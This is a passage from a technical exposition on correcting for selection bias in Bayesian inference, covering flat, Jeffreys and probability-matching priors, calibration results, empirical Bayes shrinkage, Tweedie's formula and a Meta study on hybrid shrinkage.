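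The lower end of −15.41 is implausible for a gene's effect. Even an effect of −5.87 would need an error of more than nine standard errors to give an estimate of 3.40. An experimenter who repeated the measurement until it passed the selection would need more than seven billion billion attempts on average. Only about 14 of the 100,000 simulated genes would have effects that low. The flat prior does not rule out such values, and after a one-sided selection the data no longer can either. Some statisticians therefore replace the flat prior when they adjust for selection.

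The strictness of a selection rule can matter as well as its direction. Yekutieli analysed data on 8,448 genes, comparing zebrafish with the swirl mutation to normal fish. One gene appeared to be 26% less active in the mutants, with a test statistic of −4.51. He put a flat prior on the change in activity and computed the posterior under two rules, both of which would have selected the gene.

| Rule for reporting a gene | Genes selected | Estimated reduction in activity | Probability that activity actually rose |
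|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | – | 26% | 0.1% |
| Test statistic beyond ±2.64 | 1,124 | 22% | 1.7% |
| Test statistic beyond ±4.479 | 245 | 16% | 3.8% |

(The reductions are converted from his posterior means, which are on a logarithmic scale.) The gene barely passes the stricter rule, so most of the evidence in its result is lost after accounting for selection. Yekutieli accepts that the choice of rule makes the analysis partly arbitrary, and he requires the analyst to fix the rule before seeing the data. He also suggests choosing it with the later analysis in mind, because a stricter rule prevents some false discoveries but leaves less information about the genes that pass.

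A Bayesian who accepts the likelihood principle would object to both tables, because the rows in each table use the same measurements and differ only in what the analyst would have done with other results. If nobody discarded any measurements of these genes, and the prior describes the genes, the selection rule does not change how probable each effect is. The rule still affects selective coverage, which depends on all the datasets that would have led to a report.

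### A rule that admits only the observed data

The division removes more information when the rule allows a narrower range of estimates. The earlier estimate of 2.5 favours an effect of 2 over an effect of 0 by 20.1 to 1. Suppose the researcher would have reported only estimates between 2.0 and 3.0. An effect of 2 is 16.0 times as likely as an effect of 0 to produce an estimate in that range, so dividing by 16.0 leaves odds of 1.26 to 1. With a range of 2.4 to 2.6, the odds are 1.01 to 1.

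If only the observed dataset would have passed selection, s(θ) is the probability of that dataset, which is the likelihood itself. The adjusted likelihood is then f(y; θ)/f(y; θ) = 1 for every θ, and the posterior equals the prior. With a flat prior there is no usable posterior, because a constant over the whole line cannot be rescaled to a total of 1. This result follows from the purpose of the division. If the researcher would have reported θ only after seeing this dataset, knowing that there was a report already reveals the whole dataset, so the dataset adds no further information.

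Few analysts would state such a rule on purpose, but an analyst who explores the data at length can come close to it. Bi and colleagues describe an expert and a first-year student who arrive at the same list of important mutations in a study of drug resistance. The expert used well-established methods, while the student tried many techniques from class and the internet. Each has to condition on everything they looked at. Because the student looked at more, fewer datasets would have produced the same sequence of results, so the student's final tests are expected to have less power. Bi and colleagues consider the loss of power reasonable in exchange for the freedom to explore.

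### What else to condition on

Even when p(y) is known exactly, s(θ) can have more than one version. García Rasines and Young show this in their 2025 paper on sampling models, using the example of a study whose sample size is random. The researcher tests whether θ is above 0 and, if the test succeeds, collects a second sample to learn more about θ. The researcher can calculate s(θ) by averaging over the sample sizes that might have occurred or by using only the actual one.

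Suppose a coin toss decides whether the first sample has 4 or 100 observations, each normal with mean θ and variance 1. The study passes if the sum of the observations exceeds 1.96 times the square root of the sample size. When θ = 0, a study of either size passes 2.5% of the time. When θ = 0.5, the small study passes 17% of the time and the large one nearly always, so 86% of the passing studies are large. Among studies that pass, the sample size is therefore evidence about θ, even though the coin toss that chose it doesn't depend on θ.

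Suppose the coin gives the small sample, and its four observations average 1.1. We can ignore the second sample here because its likelihood is the same in both versions. Without adjustment, the data favour θ = 0.5 over θ = 0 by 5.5 to 1. Dividing the likelihood at each θ by the chance that a sample of four passes gives odds of 1.2 to 1 in favour of θ = 0. Dividing instead by the average chance over both sample sizes gives 4.3 to 1 in favour of θ = 0. Under the averaged version, the small sample counts as evidence against θ = 0.5, because most passing studies would have been large if θ were 0.5.

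García Rasines and Young find the averaged version counter-intuitive because a researcher who had just decided to take four observations would draw a different conclusion from the same data. They offer two principles for choosing between such versions.

One approach is to follow the way the selection step used the data. The researcher's test has a 2.5% error rate at θ = 0 for each possible sample size, so the researcher was already treating the sample size as given when deciding whether to continue. The calculation of s(θ) should do the same. This argument suits an analyst who wants selective coverage among studies of the size that took place. But if the researcher repeated the whole procedure in secret, with a new coin toss each time, until a study passed, the averaged version gives the correct posterior, because the sample size of the passing study is then evidence about θ.

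The other principle uses *ancillary statistics*, which are features of the data whose distribution does not depend on the parameter of interest, θ. Under the classical Conditionality Principle, an analyst treats the observed value of such a feature as fixed. Selection complicates this because the feature's distribution can depend on θ among the selected datasets, as happens with the sample size. García Rasines and Young prove that two weaker definitions of ancillarity, designed for problems with other unknown parameters, still hold after selection. Their proofs require that the parameter of interest always has some chance of being selected, whatever the value of the ancillary statistic.

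They apply both principles to the treatment with the largest estimate. Suppose treatment 1 is selected because its estimate is 2.5 and treatment 2's is 1.5, each with a standard error of 1. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the true effects. One version of the selection probability is the chance that treatment 1 would have the larger estimate if both treatments were tested again. This is Φ((θ₁ − θ₂)/√2), which depends on the unknown θ₂. If θ₁ is 0, this probability is 0.50 when θ₂ is 0 and 0.14 when θ₂ is 1.5. The other version is the chance that a new estimate for treatment 1 would exceed treatment 2's estimate, which is held at 1.5. This is Φ(θ₁ − 1.5), which doesn't depend on θ₂ and is 0.07 when θ₁ is 0.

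García Rasines and Young give two reasons for holding the losers' results fixed. The first is that these results provide no direct information about whether the winner really has the largest effect. The second is that they are ancillary in the weaker sense. Whatever θ₁ is, some values of the other effects will fit the losers' results perfectly, so those results alone are no evidence for one value of θ₁ over another. The second reason holds only if the other effects can take any values. In a hierarchical model like Senn's, the treatments share a class mean, so the losers' results carry information about the winner.

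Treating the losers' results as fixed also simplifies the calculation, since s(θ) then depends on one unknown effect instead of all of them, but it loses some precision. In García Rasines and Young's earlier experiments with normal data, confidence intervals that allowed the losers' results to vary were 5 to 10% shorter, though they needed much more computation and were more sensitive to numerical error.

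## Choosing a prior for the adjusted posterior

When Yekutieli adjusted a gene's posterior for a one-sided rule, the 95% interval reached down to −15.41, and the flat prior did nothing to rule out such values. He would still keep the flat prior. Rasines and Young also divide by s(θ), but they say the prior has to change too. They disagree with him about which prior an analyst should use to express having no information about θ.

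### What a prior for ignorance is meant to do

Yekutieli reasons that an analyst uses a flat prior to express ignorance when everything known about θ comes from the data. Everything known about θ still comes from the data when the analyst sees only data that pass a selection rule, so the prior should still express ignorance. He adds that a decision to report only certain estimates provides no information about θ, so it gives no reason to replace the flat prior with another prior that expresses ignorance.

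Rasines and Young agree that the prior should still express ignorance, but disagree that it should be the same prior. They argue that statisticians typically design such priors to have certain properties under a particular model for the data. The flat prior suits a *location model*, in which changing θ moves the distribution of the data without altering its shape. In a location model, the flat prior influences the posterior as little as possible, and its credible intervals are also exact confidence intervals.

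Selection makes the shape of an estimate's distribution depend on θ, so a location model is no longer a location model and the usual reasons for a flat prior no longer apply. Suppose a researcher reports an estimate of θ with a standard error of 1 only if it is above 0. If θ = 4, the reported estimates have a mean of 4.00 and a standard deviation of 1.00, as they would without selection. If θ = 0, the mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.60. If θ = −4, the mean is 0.23 and the standard deviation is 0.22.

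Yekutieli's argument is stronger if the prior describes what the analyst knows, since the reporting rule adds nothing to that knowledge, but Rasines and Young's is stronger if the prior is a device for producing intervals with reliable coverage. Yekutieli also defends his flat-prior intervals partly by their coverage. He says that priors of this kind are expected to give approximately correct coverage, and infers that the intervals will approximately control the false coverage rate, so it is fair to ask how well they cover.

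### The overcorrection result

Rasines and Young answer this for a normal estimate Y with a known standard error, which the researcher reports only if it exceeds a threshold t. The analyst divides the likelihood by s(θ), uses a flat prior, and takes as an upper bound for θ the value with posterior probability α below it. Write this bound as B(α, Y). A calibrated 95% bound would lie above the true value in 95% of reported cases. Rasines and Young prove that

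P(θ ≤ B(α, Y) | Y > t) < α

for every α between 0 and 1 and every true value θ. The bounds are always too low on average, whatever the truth. Ignoring selection makes the analyst overestimate θ, and dividing by s(θ) under a flat prior makes the analyst underestimate it.

The proof compares the flat-prior posterior with a calibrated answer that needs no prior. Take the researcher who reports estimates above 1.96 and has observed 2.5. For each θ, let H(θ) be the chance that a reported estimate would be at least 2.5:

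H(θ) = Φ(θ − 2.5)/Φ(θ − 1.96).

This is 0.25 at θ = 0, 0.40 at θ = 1, 0.60 at θ = 2 and 0.95 at θ = 4. It rises from 0 to 1 as θ increases, like a cumulative probability distribution for θ. It is also calibrated by construction, meaning that if the researcher repeats the experiment with the same θ and computes H at that θ for each reported estimate, the values are uniform between 0 and 1. The point where H equals 0.95 is therefore an upper bound that covers θ in exactly 95% of reported cases. Statisticians call such a function a *confidence distribution*, a modern version of R. A. Fisher's fiducial probability.

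Rasines and Young then find the prior that would make the adjusted posterior equal to H, and it increases steadily with θ. Compared with this prior, a flat prior gives too much weight to low values of θ, which lowers every percentile of the posterior.

The table shows the size of this effect for the estimate of 2.5. The last two rows instead use the priors that Rasines and Young propose. All the figures come from direct calculation.

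| Posterior for θ | Probability that θ is below 0 | 5% point | Median | 95% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior, unadjusted | 0.6% | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Flat prior, adjusted | 49% | −5.8 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Jeffreys prior of the selection model, adjusted | 26% | −3.2 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Probability-matching prior, adjusted | 25% | −3.1 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

With the flat prior, when the estimate is 2.5 standard errors, the adjusted posterior probability that the effect is negative is close to 50%. The calibrated probability is 25%.

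The flat prior's error is safe for an analyst who wants to avoid false claims of a positive effect. If they use the flat-prior probability that θ is below 0 as a p-value, they will make such claims less often than the nominal rate. But an estimate of the effect, or an upper limit on a harm, will be too low.

García Rasines and Young later extended the proof from a sharp threshold to any rule under which a higher estimate is at least as likely to be selected as a lower one. This includes rules that add noise to the estimate before comparing it with a threshold, but not the two-sided rule in Yekutieli's gene simulation, where the adjusted flat-prior intervals performed well. He also reports intervals for a gene with an estimate of 3.40. Under the one-sided rule, both ends of the flat-prior interval lie below those of the confidence interval that conditions on selection, as one would expect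 from the proposition. Under the two-sided rule, the flat-prior interval lies inside the confidence interval instead of being shifted downward.

### The probability-matching prior

A *probability-matching* prior is one whose posterior percentiles are also exact confidence bounds. Suppose the data are n observations with mean θ and variance 1, and the researcher reports their average y only if it exceeds t. The confidence distribution is then

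H(θ; y) = Φ(√n(θ − y))/Φ(√n(θ − t)).

The posterior density has to be the slope of H with respect to θ. The density of a reported average is the slope of H with respect to y, with its sign reversed, because H falls as y rises. A posterior density is proportional to the prior times the density of the data, so dividing the one slope by the other gives the prior:

π(θ) ∝ −(∂H/∂θ)/(∂H/∂y) = 1 − h(√n(θ − t))/h(√n(θ − y)), where h(x) = φ(x)/Φ(x).

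For θ far above the threshold, this prior is nearly flat. For θ far below it, the prior falls in proportion to 1/|θ|.

The formula contains y, so the analyst cannot write this prior down before seeing the data. Rasines and Young show that no sensible alternative exists in this model, because any posterior with exact matching must equal H. They also point out that an analyst with normal data can use H directly. The prior is useful as a starting point for other models, which may have no exact confidence distribution.

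### The Jeffreys prior of the selection model

Their other proposal does not depend on y. Harold Jeffreys's general rule for expressing ignorance makes the prior proportional to the square root of the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the data can be expected to distinguish θ from nearby values. For a normal mean without selection, the information is the same at every θ, so the rule gives the flat prior.

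Rasines and Young apply the recipe to the density of the selected data, f(y; θ)p(y)/s(θ). Taking the logarithm and differentiating twice with respect to θ leaves −n from the normal density and minus the second derivative of log s(θ). Reversing the signs gives the information, and hence the prior:

π(θ) ∝ {n + (d²/dθ²) log s(θ)}^½.

For the one-sided rule, let x = √n(θ − t), the distance from the threshold to the true value in standard errors. The prior is then proportional to

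{1 − x h(x) − h(x)²}^½.

The expression in braces is the variance of a normal variable with mean x and variance 1, given that it exceeds 0. The Jeffreys prior is therefore proportional to the standard deviation of the reported estimates. With the threshold at 1.96 and a standard error of 1, this standard deviation is 0.95 at θ = 4, 0.45 at θ = 1, 0.34 at θ = 0 and 0.18 at θ = −3. When θ is far below the threshold, the reported estimates cluster just above the threshold and their distribution changes little with θ. They therefore provide little information about θ, and the prior gives such values of θ less weight.

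The Jeffreys prior, like the matching prior, falls in proportion to 1/|θ| far below the threshold. This cancels the factor |θ| in the lower tail of the flat-prior posterior. The tail is still long when the estimate is close to the threshold, but the table for the estimate of 2.5 shows how much difference the factor makes.

If the researcher uses only n₁ of the n observations for selection, the prior becomes {1 − γ[x h(x) + h(x)²]}^½, where γ = n₁/n and x = √n₁(θ − t). This prior gets closer to flat as γ falls.

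A two-sided rule reverses the pattern. Under Yekutieli's rule of ±3.111, the reported estimates for a gene with no effect are either above 3.111 or below −3.111, so their standard deviation is about 3.4. The general formula therefore gives an effect of 0 about 3.4 times the weight of a very large effect, which would strengthen the shrinkage towards 0. Rasines and Young tested their priors on one-sided rules, so their tests do not show how well the formula works for a two-sided rule.

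### Coverage with 20 observations

Rasines and Young computed the coverage of upper bounds for 20 observations with variance 1 and a threshold of 0. The table gives some of their results, with the chance of selection added. The median columns show how often the median lies above the true value, which should be 50% of the time.

| True θ | Data used for selection | Chance of selection | 95% bound, flat | 95% bound, Jeffreys | Median, flat | Median, Jeffreys |
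|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | all | 1.3% | 73.8% | 93.8% | 25.0% | 46.5% |
| −0.5 | three quarters | 2.6% | 94.4% | 95.2% | 45.8% | 50.2% |
| −0.5 | half | 5.7% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 48.7% | 50.1% |
| 0 | all | 50% | 79.4% | 92.9% | 33.1% | 47.7% |
| 0 | half | 50% | 94.5% | 95.0% | 47.3% | 49.8% |
| 0.5 | all | 98.7% | 90.8% | 93.9% | 46.9% | 50.9% |

When the researcher uses all the data for selection and θ is −0.5, the flat-prior median is too low in three quarters of the reported cases. The two-sided interval from the 5% point to the 95% point should contain θ 90% of the time, but it does so 72% of the time with the flat prior and 89% with the Jeffreys prior. The flat prior also does poorly when selection is common. At θ = 0, where half of all datasets pass, its 95% bound covers θ only 79% of the time.

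Holding back a quarter of the data nearly removes the problem for the 95% bound, and with half held back the priors perform almost equally well. The proposition still applies in those rows, but it establishes only the direction of the error, which is small here. The same figures apply when a researcher adds noise before selection. For example, holding back half the observations gives the same selection function as adding a normal draw with the same variance as the overall average.

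The Jeffreys prior is not perfectly calibrated, and Rasines and Young have numerical evidence, but no proof, that it comes close. For other types of data, they convert the parameter to a scale on which its estimate has a constant standard error in large samples, and apply the normal-data prior on that scale. For a success rate θ, the converted parameter is arcsin √θ. They tested this on exponential and inverse Gaussian data with samples of 10, 30 and 80, using 80% of each sample for selection. They chose true parameter values that gave selection probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The Jeffreys and matching priors performed almost identically, and much better than the ordinary Jeffreys prior, which ignores selection.

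Rasines and Young also tested the Jeffreys version on several normal populations, all with true mean 0. They selected the population with the largest sample mean and took as many new observations from it as it had in the selection stage. With 2 to 20 populations, nominal 90% intervals covered the selected population's mean between 88.7% and 91.3% of the time. When the variance of the data was also unknown, the matching prior caused numerical problems, and they used only the Jeffreys prior. In his lecture notes, García Rasines says the Jeffreys prior is more stable to compute and gives almost identical results.

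### Why more data do not settle the matter

In ordinary problems, analysts with plenty of data seldom worry much about the prior. The *Bernstein–von Mises theorem* justifies this. As the sample grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on an efficient estimate, under any fixed prior that is smooth and positive near the true value. Bayesian 95% intervals then contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples, and Bayesian and frequentist analyses agree in practice.

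In the March 2026 version of their large-sample paper, García Rasines and Young prove that this agreement generally fails for the adjusted posterior. A fixed prior still loses its influence as the sample grows, but the adjusted posterior approaches the posterior from a single normal observation under selection, with a flat prior. This limit is usually not normal, and for a one-sided rule it overcorrects in the same way as before.

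Suppose a researcher has 10,000 observations with variance 1, so the standard error of their average is 0.01, and reports the average only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A normal prior for θ with mean 0 and variance 1 is practically flat within ten standard errors of 0, since its density varies by only half a percent between −0.1 and 0.1. So if the average is 2.5 standard errors above 0, the adjusted posterior is almost the same as in the earlier table, with a 49% probability that θ is negative and a 90% interval from −0.058 to 0.033. This interval is narrow in absolute terms, but measured in standard errors it is as badly placed as the interval from a single observation.

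The disagreement persists in larger samples because the threshold moves with the standard error, as it does in any significance test at a fixed level. In the coverage table, θ = −0.5 lies 2.24 standard errors below the threshold. With 2,000 observations and a true value the same number of standard errors below the threshold, the flat-prior bound would again cover 73.8%. If θ is a fixed distance above the threshold, its selection probability approaches 1 as the sample grows, and the ordinary theorem applies. The disagreement that remains concerns true values within a few standard errors of the threshold, where selection is uncertain.

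The proof needs several assumptions:

- The observations are independent draws from one distribution with a small, fixed number of parameters, and the likelihood is smooth enough for the usual normal approximation to hold. The result does not cover regression with fixed predictors, models with very many parameters, or nonparametric models.
- The derivative of the log likelihood for a single observation does not have very heavy tails. Either this derivative has a partly continuous distribution, or the selection functions in the limiting normal model do not jump or become ever steeper.
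- The prior density is continuous and positive at the true value, and enough data can distinguish the true value from values a fixed distance away.
- The chance of selection at the true value does not shrink to zero as the sample grows.

The last assumption excludes the case where the threshold stays at or above 0 and θ is a fixed negative number. Selection then becomes ever rarer as the sample grows, and García Rasines and Young warn that the normal approximation may fail. The theorem covers the researcher with 10,000 observations if θ is 0, because the chance of selection is then 2.5% at any sample size, but not if θ is −0.5. An analyst who held back some data can check the assumption by estimating θ from them and computing the selection probability at that estimate.

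For normal data, García Rasines and Young also identify the cases where a fixed prior can be exactly calibrated. The logarithm of the selection function must be at most quadratic in the data, and the calibrated prior is then flat. Conditioning on an exact noisy value meets this condition, but selection by a threshold does not. Suppose the researcher adds a standard normal draw to the estimate of 2.5, gets 3.0, and uses only this noisy value to decide whether to report. Given the value 3.0, the original estimate is normal with mean (θ + 3.0)/2 and variance 1/2. Twice the original estimate minus the noisy value, here 2 × 2.5 − 3.0 = 2.0, is therefore normal around θ with a standard error of 1.41. A flat prior gives a 95% interval of −0.8 to 4.8 with exact coverage. The loss of precision is the same as from splitting the data in half.

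When the analyst conditions only on the fact that the noisy value passed, the flat prior still overcorrects. In simulations with exponential data, García Rasines and Young found that noise reduced the miscalibration, but it was still clear at sample sizes of 50 and 100.

### Whether such priors are still Bayesian

Both replacement priors depend on the selection rule and the sample size, and the matching prior also depends on the data. This dependence is enough to rule them out for someone who regards a prior as a statement of belief, since a researcher's beliefs about a drug do not change when a journal raises its threshold. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) treats the prior's independence from the design as a consequence of the likelihood principle.

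Statisticians who choose priors by formal rule have long let the prior depend on the design of the experiment. Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, show that the Jeffreys prior usually changes with the rule for ending an experiment. For a single parameter, it is the ordinary Jeffreys prior times the square root of the expected sample size. The two experimenters discussed earlier, who each saw 7 successes and 3 failures, would therefore use different priors. The one who planned ten trials has a Jeffreys prior proportional to θ^(−½)(1 − θ)^(−½) and a posterior mean of 0.68. The one who waited for the third failure has a prior proportional to θ^(−½)(1 − θ)^(−1) and a posterior mean of 0.71. If they had used the same prior, their posteriors would have been the same. Using the Jeffreys prior of the selection model extends this practice from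 stopping rules to selection rules.

A prior that depends on the design can also represent belief. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) describes Gunel and Dickey's priors for tables of counts, which differ according to which totals the experimenter fixed in advance. Gunel and Dickey interpreted these as subjective priors in which the analyst has conditioned on the design. The same argument can justify a prior that depends on the selection rule if the rule reveals what the researcher knew about θ. It does not justify the Jeffreys formula, which changes the prior even when the researcher chose the threshold by convention.

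The Jeffreys prior also depends on the sample size, so the analyst cannot update the first-stage posterior with new data, as Bayes' theorem would require for a single prior. Suppose a researcher uses 20 observations to pass a threshold of 0 and later collects 20 more. Under the Jeffreys formula, the weight of θ = −0.5 relative to a large positive θ is 0.32 before the second sample and 0.74 once the formula includes it. García Rasines explains in his lecture notes that this dependence is necessary because a prior that stays the same as the sample grows ends up giving too much weight to values with a low selection probability, as the large-sample result implies. Under a one-sided rule, the analyst has to choose between a fixed prior and calibrated bounds.

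The matching prior's dependence on the observed data is a more serious departure. *The General Formulation of Loss-Based Priors for Parameter Spaces* (2026) allows priors in general to use the recorded predictors in a regression, which belong to the design, but says that using quantities estimated from the outcomes violates the likelihood principle. By this standard, the matching prior violates it. Two researchers with the same rule and the same ignorance would have different priors if one observed 2.5 and the other 3.5. Their posteriors do not come from a single joint distribution of parameter and data, so the usual Bayesian guarantee of coverage averaged over the prior does not apply. The result is better described as a frequentist confidence distribution in Bayesian notation.

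If the researcher repeated an experiment until it passed, Bayes' theorem requires dividing by s(θ), but no similar argument justifies changing the prior because of the unreported failures. A Bayesian could therefore let the selection rule affect the conclusions through the division in that case and still insist on a prior that reflects only what is known about θ.

That position requires an actual prior, and a flat one is inadequate. In the example with the estimate of 2.5, the flat prior treats an effect between −6 and −5 as being as plausible in advance as one between 0 and 1, and after the division the data cannot correct this. An analyst who knows that effects beyond five standard errors are rare should include that knowledge in the prior, which will help more than using either default. Estimates of similar parameters can often show how rare such effects are. Without such knowledge, if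 the selection rule was one-sided and used all the data, the Jeffreys prior of the selection model is the better default for anyone who wants calibrated bounds.

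## Estimating the prior from all the candidates

An analyst who has results for many similar candidates can use them to estimate how the true effects are distributed, and use that distribution as the prior for each candidate. If the distribution is accurate, the ordinary posterior shrinks the winner's estimate by the right amount on average and, by Dawid's argument, does not need to be divided by s(θ). Statisticians call this *empirical Bayes* when they treat the estimated distribution as known, and *multilevel* or hierarchical modelling when they allow for uncertainty about it.

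Dividing by s(θ) uses the selection rule and the winner's estimate, but not the other candidates' results. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, which covers studies that scan the genome for influential variants, remarks that such a correction "essentially fails to acknowledge the existence" of the other variants. Empirical Bayes uses the other candidates' results and does not require specifying the selection rule.

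### Fitting a normal distribution to ten estimates

Suppose each estimate yᵢ is normal around its true effect θᵢ with variance 1, and the true effects are normal with mean μ and variance τ². The estimates then have mean μ and variance 1 + τ², because the measurement error adds to the real differences. The analyst can therefore estimate μ by the average of the estimates, and τ² by their variance minus 1 (or 0 if that is negative). The posterior mean weights yᵢ by its precision, 1, and μ by its precision, 1/τ², which gives

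μ + [τ²/(1 + τ²)] × (yᵢ − μ).

Suppose the laboratory's ten estimates are 2.5, 1.5, 1.1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, −0.2, −0.5, −0.9 and −1.7. Their average is 0.3 and their variance is 1.50, so τ² is about 0.50 and each estimate shrinks to a third of its original distance from the average. The winner's estimate falls from 2.5 to 1.03. If the ten estimates had the same average but a variance of 3, the winner's estimate would shrink to two thirds of its original distance and end at 1.77. Independent wide priors would leave it near 2.5 in both cases.

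This kind of shrinkage also has a frequentist justification. Gu's *Empirical Bayes Methods* gives the result of James and Stein, who multiplied each of n estimates by 1 − (n − 2)/Σyᵢ². With three or more candidates, this reduces the expected squared error, averaged over the candidates, whatever the true effects are. For ten treatments that do nothing, the average squared error is at most 0.2, compared with 1 for the raw estimates. But only the average is guaranteed to improve, and the error for one unusual candidate can increase.

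### Multilevel models in place of multiple-comparison corrections

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, recommend multilevel models instead of corrections such as Bonferroni's. They object that the usual corrections guard against finding an effect where the true effect is exactly zero, because they think true effects in social science are rarely exactly zero. They worry more about getting the sign of an effect wrong or badly misjudging its size. The usual corrections widen the intervals without changing the estimates, while a multilevel model moves the estimates closer together.

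Shrinkage makes differences between candidates less significant because it reduces the estimated difference proportionally more than the uncertainty. For two candidates, each with a standard error of 1, it multiplies the difference by τ²/(1 + τ²) but its standard deviation only by the square root of that fraction. The z-score, which is the ratio of the two, is therefore also multiplied by the square root. In the laboratory's trial, the best and worst treatments differ by 4.2. The z-score for this difference is 2.97 without shrinkage and 1.71 with it, so shrinkage makes the difference no longer significant at the 5% level.

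Gelman and colleagues used data from eight American schools that each tested a coaching programme for a college admission exam. The largest raw estimate was a gain of 28 points, with a standard error of 15. The multilevel estimates for the eight schools lie between 5 and 11 points, and the highest, 11, is for that same school. Gelman and colleagues then simulated 1,000 sets of eight schools with these standard errors, drawing the true effects from a normal distribution. Each set has 28 pairs of schools to compare.

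| Standard deviation of true effects | Method | Comparisons that were significant | Significant comparisons with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Classical, uncorrected | 7% | 63% |
| 5 points | Multilevel | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 points | Classical, uncorrected | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Multilevel | 3% | 96% |

With the smaller effects, the classical analysis found at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, and the multilevel analysis did in 5%. The simulations somewhat favour the multilevel model because the true effects were normally distributed, as the model assumes.

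The adjustment can also be milder than a standard correction. Gelman and colleagues compared average mathematics scores across American states, where the real differences are large relative to the errors. Their multilevel model identified more differences than a correction for the false discovery rate did. A Bonferroni correction depends on the number of comparisons, while a multilevel model also uses the evidence about how much the candidates really differ.

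### Tweedie's formula

The true effects need not follow a normal distribution. Let g(θ) be their distribution, with any shape, and let the density of the estimates be

m(y) = ∫ φ(y − θ)g(θ) dθ.

The slope of φ(y − θ) as y changes is (θ − y)φ(y − θ), so the slope of m is

m′(y) = ∫ (θ − y)φ(y − θ)g(θ) dθ.

Dividing by m(y) turns the right-hand side into the posterior average of θ − y. The posterior mean is therefore

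E(θ | y) = y + m′(y)/m(y),

where m′(y)/m(y) is the slope of log m(y). If the estimates have a standard error of σ, the slope is multiplied by σ². This is *Tweedie's formula*. Herbert Robbins published it in 1956 and credited it to a letter from the statistician Maurice Tweedie, although Banerjee, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data*, also cite papers by Dyson (1926) and Eddington (1940).

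The formula contains g only through m, which the analyst can estimate from a histogram of the estimates. Suppose a laboratory screens 10,000 compounds, of which 9,000 have no effect and 1,000 have an effect of 3. About 107 estimates will fall between 2.3 and 2.5, and about 98 between 2.5 and 2.7. The logarithm of the count falls by 0.088 over a distance of 0.2, a slope of −0.44, so the formula gives a posterior mean of 2.06 for a compound with an estimate of 2.5. The exact answer, which requires knowing how many compounds have an effect and how large it is, is 2.07.

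Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) argues for using the formula to correct selection bias. The largest few of many estimates are likely to be much too high, and the formula corrects them without the analyst having to choose a prior. But it needs many estimates near the one being corrected, and selected estimates are usually in the tail, where there are few others. In the example, the expected counts on either side of 6 are about 1.2 and 0.7, too few to estimate a slope. Efron therefore fits a smooth curve to the logarithm of the density, so the correction in the tail depends on the type of curve.

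Fitting a normal distribution avoids this difficulty but can give badly wrong estimates if the true effects are not normally distributed. The effects of the 10,000 compounds have mean 0.3 and variance 0.81. The table compares the exact posterior means with those from a normal prior with the same mean and variance.

| Estimate | Exact posterior mean | Posterior mean with the normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
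| 1 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| 2.5 | 2.07 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 1.96 |

A normal prior shrinks every estimate by the same fraction, which is too little for the many compounds that do nothing and too much for the few that work.

### Hybrid shrinkage at Meta

The 2025 study by researchers at Meta, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, keeps the simplicity of the normal model but lets the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments. Experiment i has an estimate yᵢ with variance σᵢ², and its true effect is normal with mean m₀ and variance kᵢτ². The factor kᵢ has a distribution of its own, an inverse gamma with parameters a/2 and b/2. Given kᵢ, the posterior mean is

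m₀ + [kᵢτ²/(σᵢ² + kᵢτ²)] × (yᵢ − m₀).

Setting kᵢ = 1 for every experiment gives the ordinary normal model, which the study calls global shrinkage. In the hybrid model, an estimate far from m₀ makes a large kᵢ more probable, so it shrinks less. Averaged over kᵢ, the prior is a t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. Fixing kᵢ at its most probable value given the data avoids slow computation. For example, when m₀ = 0, σᵢ² = τ² = 1 and a = b = 3, global shrinkage halves every estimate, so 1 becomes 0.50 and 5 becomes 2.50. With the same values, hybrid shrinkage turns 1 into 0.37 and 5 into 3.73.

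The researchers tested both versions in simulations where the prior or the selection model was wrong. In the first, the true effects had a different mean from the prior. In the second, they followed a heavy-tailed t distribution. In the third, selection was partly hidden: each experiment had two correlated effects and had to meet the selection rule on both, but the analyst modelled only one. This breaks the condition that the posterior must use all the data the selection depended on. Global shrinkage did best when its prior was correct. Hybrid shrinkage was more robust to the errors and outperformed the unadjusted estimates in all three settings.

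The study also used 167 real experiments that Meta had run twice, so that the second run could serve as a check on the first.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Mean absolute error (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.92 | 1.280 |
| Global shrinkage | 0.91 | 1.121 |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 0.91 | 1.012 |

Hybrid shrinkage reduced the error by 21% and global shrinkage by 12%. Both reductions would probably be larger if the error were measured against the true effects, because noise in the replications adds to the measured error of every method.

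The differences in coverage are too small to show which method has better coverage. A difference of 0.01 is one or two experiments out of 167, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.023. Coverage is also a weak test for bias. If every estimate were half a standard error too high, 90% intervals would still contain the truth 86% of the time. The figures do show that shrinkage caused no serious loss of coverage on average, even though it makes the intervals narrower.

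These results do not show that unadjusted intervals are safe after selection. The study does not say that all 167 experiments had passed a launch rule, and an average over all of them could hide poor coverage among those with the largest estimates. The replications are also noisy. If both runs have the same standard error, a 90% interval for the true effect contains the second estimate only 76% of the time. Coverage above 0.9 therefore suggests that the intervals allowed for the replications' noise, or that the replications were much more precise than the original experiments. Allowing for this noise widens the intervals, which would make errors in the original estimates harder to detect.

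### Too few candidates, or candidates that are not alike

Empirical Bayes works best with many candidates, but product tests often compare only two versions. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman and colleagues estimate the variance of the true means from two versions as half of

(y₁ − y₂)² − σ₁² − σ₂²,

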